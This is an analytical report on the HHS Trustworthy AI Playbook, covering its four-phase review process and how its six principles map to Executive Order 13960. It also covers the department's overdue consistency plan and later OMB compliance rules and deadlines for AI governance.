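HHS wrote the Playbook mainly for division leaders and program and project managers, rather than for staff who use AI tools day to day. The department expected leaders to write policies for their divisions and weigh the risks of new AI investments. It expected managers to build the principles into project requirements and oversee projects from start to finish. Eleven people from seven divisions, including the FDA, CDC and CMS, contributed to the Playbook. None came from NIH, which reported almost half the entries in the first public inventory.

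The Playbook divides the life of an AI system into four phases, each with its own review.

1. **Initiation and concept.** Leaders decide whether AI suits the problem. In the business case review, they compare it with other approaches and weigh its benefits against its risks.
2. **Research and design.** The team chooses its data and methods. The initial risk review sets the requirements for testing.
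3. **Develop, train and deploy.** The team builds and tests the system. In the risk validation review, leaders check that it has met those requirements before launch.
4. **Operate and maintain.** The team monitors the system and retrains it when necessary. Routine reviews take place at least once a year.

Each review can end in approval, approval with conditions or refusal. If a review in the last phase ends in refusal, the division pauses or retires the system. A division that gave all its AI a routine review would therefore have done much of what section 5 of the order required.

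HHS was more specific in places than the order, which sets no interval for testing and specifies no human roles. HHS recommended that each system have a sponsor (a federal employee responsible for its compliance) and a custodian (who manages it day to day). Both would formally renew their responsibility every year, or every six months for systems that could do the most harm. HHS also "strongly recommended" independent testing for systems with a high or critical potential for harm.

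### From nine principles to six

HHS regrouped the order's nine principles into six and matched the two sets as follows.

| Playbook principle | Matching principles in the order |
| --- | --- |
| Fair / Impartial | 1. Lawful and respectful of the nation's values |
| Transparent / Explainable | 5. Understandable; 8. Transparent |
| Responsible / Accountable | 6. Responsible and traceable; 7. Regularly monitored; 9. Accountable |
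| Safe / Secure | 4. Safe, secure and resilient |
| Privacy | 4. Safe, secure and resilient |
| Robust / Reliable | 2. Purposeful and performance-driven; 3. Accurate, reliable and effective |

All nine principles are included, but privacy is oddly placed under security, while the order names it under lawfulness. A secure system can still violate privacy, for instance if an agency collects health records for one purpose and then trains a model on them for another.

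HHS's mapping links the order's first principle only to the guidance on fairness, but the detailed chapters mostly fix this. In them, HHS told project teams to identify the privacy laws that apply, check the design against them, and describe how people can decline to provide information. For systems that collect personal or health information, teams should also update the privacy impact assessment at least every three years. The order doesn't spell out this much. The mapping would mainly mislead someone who used it to check a system against the first principle.

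HHS applied the broader duty to obey the law less well. The order's first principle covers all law, but HHS defined the matching principle as equitable treatment. In the first phase, it told leaders to look for laws "related to bias and discrimination", and in the next, to comply with the laws they found. That search could miss a due process problem, such as a benefits system that gives people no notice of a decision. HHS asked broader legal questions in later reviews, so a careful team might still catch the problem, but only after the project had received funding.

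The order's requirement that benefits "significantly outweigh the risks" is also hard to find. HHS placed it under Robust / Reliable, a principle it defined as the ability to learn and to produce accurate, reliable outputs consistent with the original design. That definition doesn't require weighing benefits against risks, and a very accurate model can still do more harm than good.

The test reappears in the review checklists. Before funding a project, leaders should ask whether its expected benefits outweigh its potential risks. Failing this test is one of the grounds for refusing a project after the design phase and in the yearly reviews. But the checklists omit the word "significantly", which appears only in an appendix that reprints the order's principles. A project whose benefits barely exceeded its risks could therefore pass, even though the order directs agencies to seek uses whose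 benefits significantly outweigh the risks.

HHS left the checklists out of its executive summary and directed readers to OCAIO's intranet for the full Playbook. An outside reader who saw only the summary could reasonably have concluded that the test no longer existed.

### The call-center bot

In one of the Playbook's examples, an HHS agency has an automated system that routes callers with questions about benefits claims. The agency introduces an AI bot that recognizes what a caller says, works out the question, composes an answer and speaks it. HHS listed six ways the bot could fail but did not give a safeguard for each. The table pairs each failure with the closest advice elsewhere in the Playbook.

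| What goes wrong | Closest safeguard |
| --- | --- |
| The bot relies on data from before a change in the law, so its answers are out of date | Watch for new laws, update the bot through a formal change process and retest it |
| An attacker gets in and private data leaks | Simulate attacks before launch, encrypt data, restrict access, and strip or mask personal details |
| The agency intends the bot to reduce the number of claims it pays | Ask in the business case review whether the purpose fits HHS's values, and refuse the project if it is not justified |
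| The bot does not understand the dialects of non-native speakers | Use representative data and compare the bot's performance across groups |
| The bot does not explain its answers well enough | Ask callers what they need to know, then test the answers against those requirements |
| The bot does not work for people who are hard of hearing | Check the effects on protected classes, including people with disabilities, and consult those affected |

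The advice on changes in the law is the most practical because HHS worked through a similar case, in which Congress changes how an agency distributes benefits a year after the agency launches a chatbot, and inquiries rise sharply. The agency updates the chatbot through its change process, reviews the privacy assessment and retests the answers for fairness.

A competent team could also test for most of the other failures. Testing would not catch the plan to pay fewer claims, because the bot would be doing what the agency wanted. The main safeguard is for leaders to question their own purpose, but the leaders who want the savings also run the review. HHS suggested consulting lawyers, civil rights and ethics offices, and the people affected, but gave none of them a veto.

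### Advice instead of rules

The order uses the word "shall", but HHS only "encouraged" divisions to assess their systems, in a document that was not formal policy. HHS also summarized the order as having two requirements, to follow the principles and to prepare an inventory. The summary left out the consistency plan that HHS had to write, so a division head who relied on it would not have learned of that requirement.

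There was a good case for flexible guidance. HHS uses AI to sort grant applications, look for billing fraud and answer questions about building security, and no single set of tests would suit all three. In its fraud example, the Playbook suggests that a model should catch more than 90% of fraud cases and wrongly flag fewer than 10% of the others. If 100 of 10,000 bills were fraudulent, a model at those limits would catch 90 of them and flag 990 honest bills, or 11 for every fraud it found. This might be acceptable if a person investigates each flag, as in HHS's example, but not if the system automatically withholds payment.

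Flexibility also made sense because OMB had not yet issued its guidance, and HHS might have had to rewrite a binding policy within a few years. Mek called the Playbook "an initial step", and HHS intended it as a framework for later policies.

However, these are only reasons to let divisions choose their tests, and the order already required them to review their systems. HHS could have set a deadline for every division to finish its review and report the results, while leaving the methods to the people who knew the systems. Instead, it asked divisions to send OCAIO their lists of AI uses but not the results of their reviews. Headquarters therefore had no routine way to learn which systems had passed, failed or never been reviewed.

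A consistent baseline across a large agency can also build public trust, according to a JD Supra legal analysis of HHS's later AI strategy and compliance plan. The Playbook could not provide that baseline because each division decided how much of it to use.

### The missing consistency plan

The consistency plan was due in August 2022. In September 2023, GAO found that HHS had not written even part of one. GAO gave the Environmental Protection Agency partial credit for a document it had not formally approved, and NASA partial credit for a plan that did not explain what to do with AI that did not comply. HHS had published the Playbook two years earlier, but it contained general advice on building trustworthy AI, not a plan for particular systems.

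The Commerce and Interior departments told GAO they had found their AI uses already consistent with the order. HHS was instead one of four agencies that said they were planning the work or had started it. GAO did not say which was true of HHS, and neither would explain why the department was more than a year late.

GAO recommended that HHS write the plan, and HHS agreed. It said in its response that it looked forward to carrying out Biden's October 2023 order and OMB's related guidance on managing risk. HHS may have expected that following the new rules would also satisfy the old requirement. According to GAO, HHS had sent no update by July 2024, while Commerce expected to finish its own work by the end of that year and Interior by January 2025.

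The recommendation was still open on September 3, 2025. GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2025), a letter to chief information officer Clark Minor, listed it among 82 that needed his attention. The letter's opening summary covered selected recommendations on subjects such as cybersecurity and disease surveillance, but did not include the one on the AI plan.

The recommendation probably stayed open because HHS did not have a finished plan. HHS had agreed to the recommendation and could have closed it by showing GAO such a plan. This is not proof, since HHS did not have to publish a plan and may have failed to tell GAO about its progress.

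### What the 16 retired uses show

HHS marked 16 use cases as retired in its 2024 inventory. This doesn't show that it was enforcing the order, because "retired" only means that a use has ended. A division might end one because a pilot failed, a contract ran out or a better product became available. In the Playbook, HHS gave two ordinary reasons for retiring AI: it no longer suits the task, or it is no longer cost-effective.

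Showing that HHS retired a system for breaching the order would require a record that someone compared the system with the principles, found a breach and shut it down for that reason. The consistency plan would have been the natural place to record such decisions. Even if HHS dropped some of the 16 systems because they were too risky, it may have done so to comply with newer OMB rules.

### Binding rules from OMB

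OMB issued those rules in March 2024 in memorandum M-24-10, as part of carrying out Biden's order. The memorandum set minimum practices, including testing and impact assessments, for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to adopt the practices or stop using the AI, unless they had a waiver or an extension.

M-24-10 also required each agency that used AI to send OMB a compliance plan and publish it. In its plan, HHS (2025) said that OCAIO would work with every division to carry out the memorandum. GAO still listed HHS's separate consistency plan as unfinished.

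In April 2025, after Trump revoked Biden's order, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21. The new memo still required minimum practices, but for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety.

This category is much narrower than the scope of the 2020 order. The order's principles apply both to a bot that decides benefits claims and to one that only explains how to file them. The minimum practices would cover the first bot but probably not the second. Since HHS put so few uses in the Biden administration's similar category, the binding rules may leave out nearly all of the department's AI.

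### The April 2026 deadline

In its September 2025 compliance plan, HHS promised that all its divisions would apply the minimum practices to high-impact AI by April 3, 2026. Divisions would stop using any tool that missed the deadline until it complied. The promise did not apply where law or government-wide guidance prevented compliance, and HHS could also grant waivers. It was still much firmer than the order, which required agencies to "strive" to carry out a consistency plan.

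HHS planned to develop its waiver procedure, and its metrics for judging which uses might be high-impact, during fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Fiscal year 2026 ended on September 30, almost six months after the deadline, so divisions might have had to decide which systems to fix or stop before HHS had finished the procedure and metrics.

Divisions also depended on their suppliers. HHS said it might ask contractors to take voluntary steps, such as updating their documentation or testing. If a contractor refused and the division could not meet the requirements without its help, the division would have to get a waiver or stop using the product.

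Senior officials had a larger role than in 2021. HHS set up an AI governance board, led by the deputy secretary, to oversee major AI decisions and meet at least twice a year. HHS's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* also puts governance, risk management and public trust first, whereas the 2021 strategy it replaced listed trustworthy AI last of four focus areas. But HHS mentioned neither Executive Order 13960 nor the Playbook in the compliance plan, and it offered no separate process for checking lower-risk AI against the nine principles.

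The compliance plan is evidence of what HHS intended, but it does not show whether its divisions met the April 3 deadline. The 2025 inventory cannot settle that question either, because HHS published it more than two months before the deadline. A list of every high-impact use, showing whether each one had met the requirements, received a waiver or stopped, would be better evidence.

An audit by the department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) may provide an answer. The project announcement, *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cites the department's growing reliance on AI for work such as disease surveillance and fraud detection. The auditors will examine whether HHS has established AI governance that meets federal and departmental requirements, according to a July 2026 notice from the law firm Hooper Lundy, *HHS OIG Updates Work Plan to Include HHS AI Audit*. That scope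 is broad enough to cover both the April deadline and the consistency plan, though the notice mentions neither.
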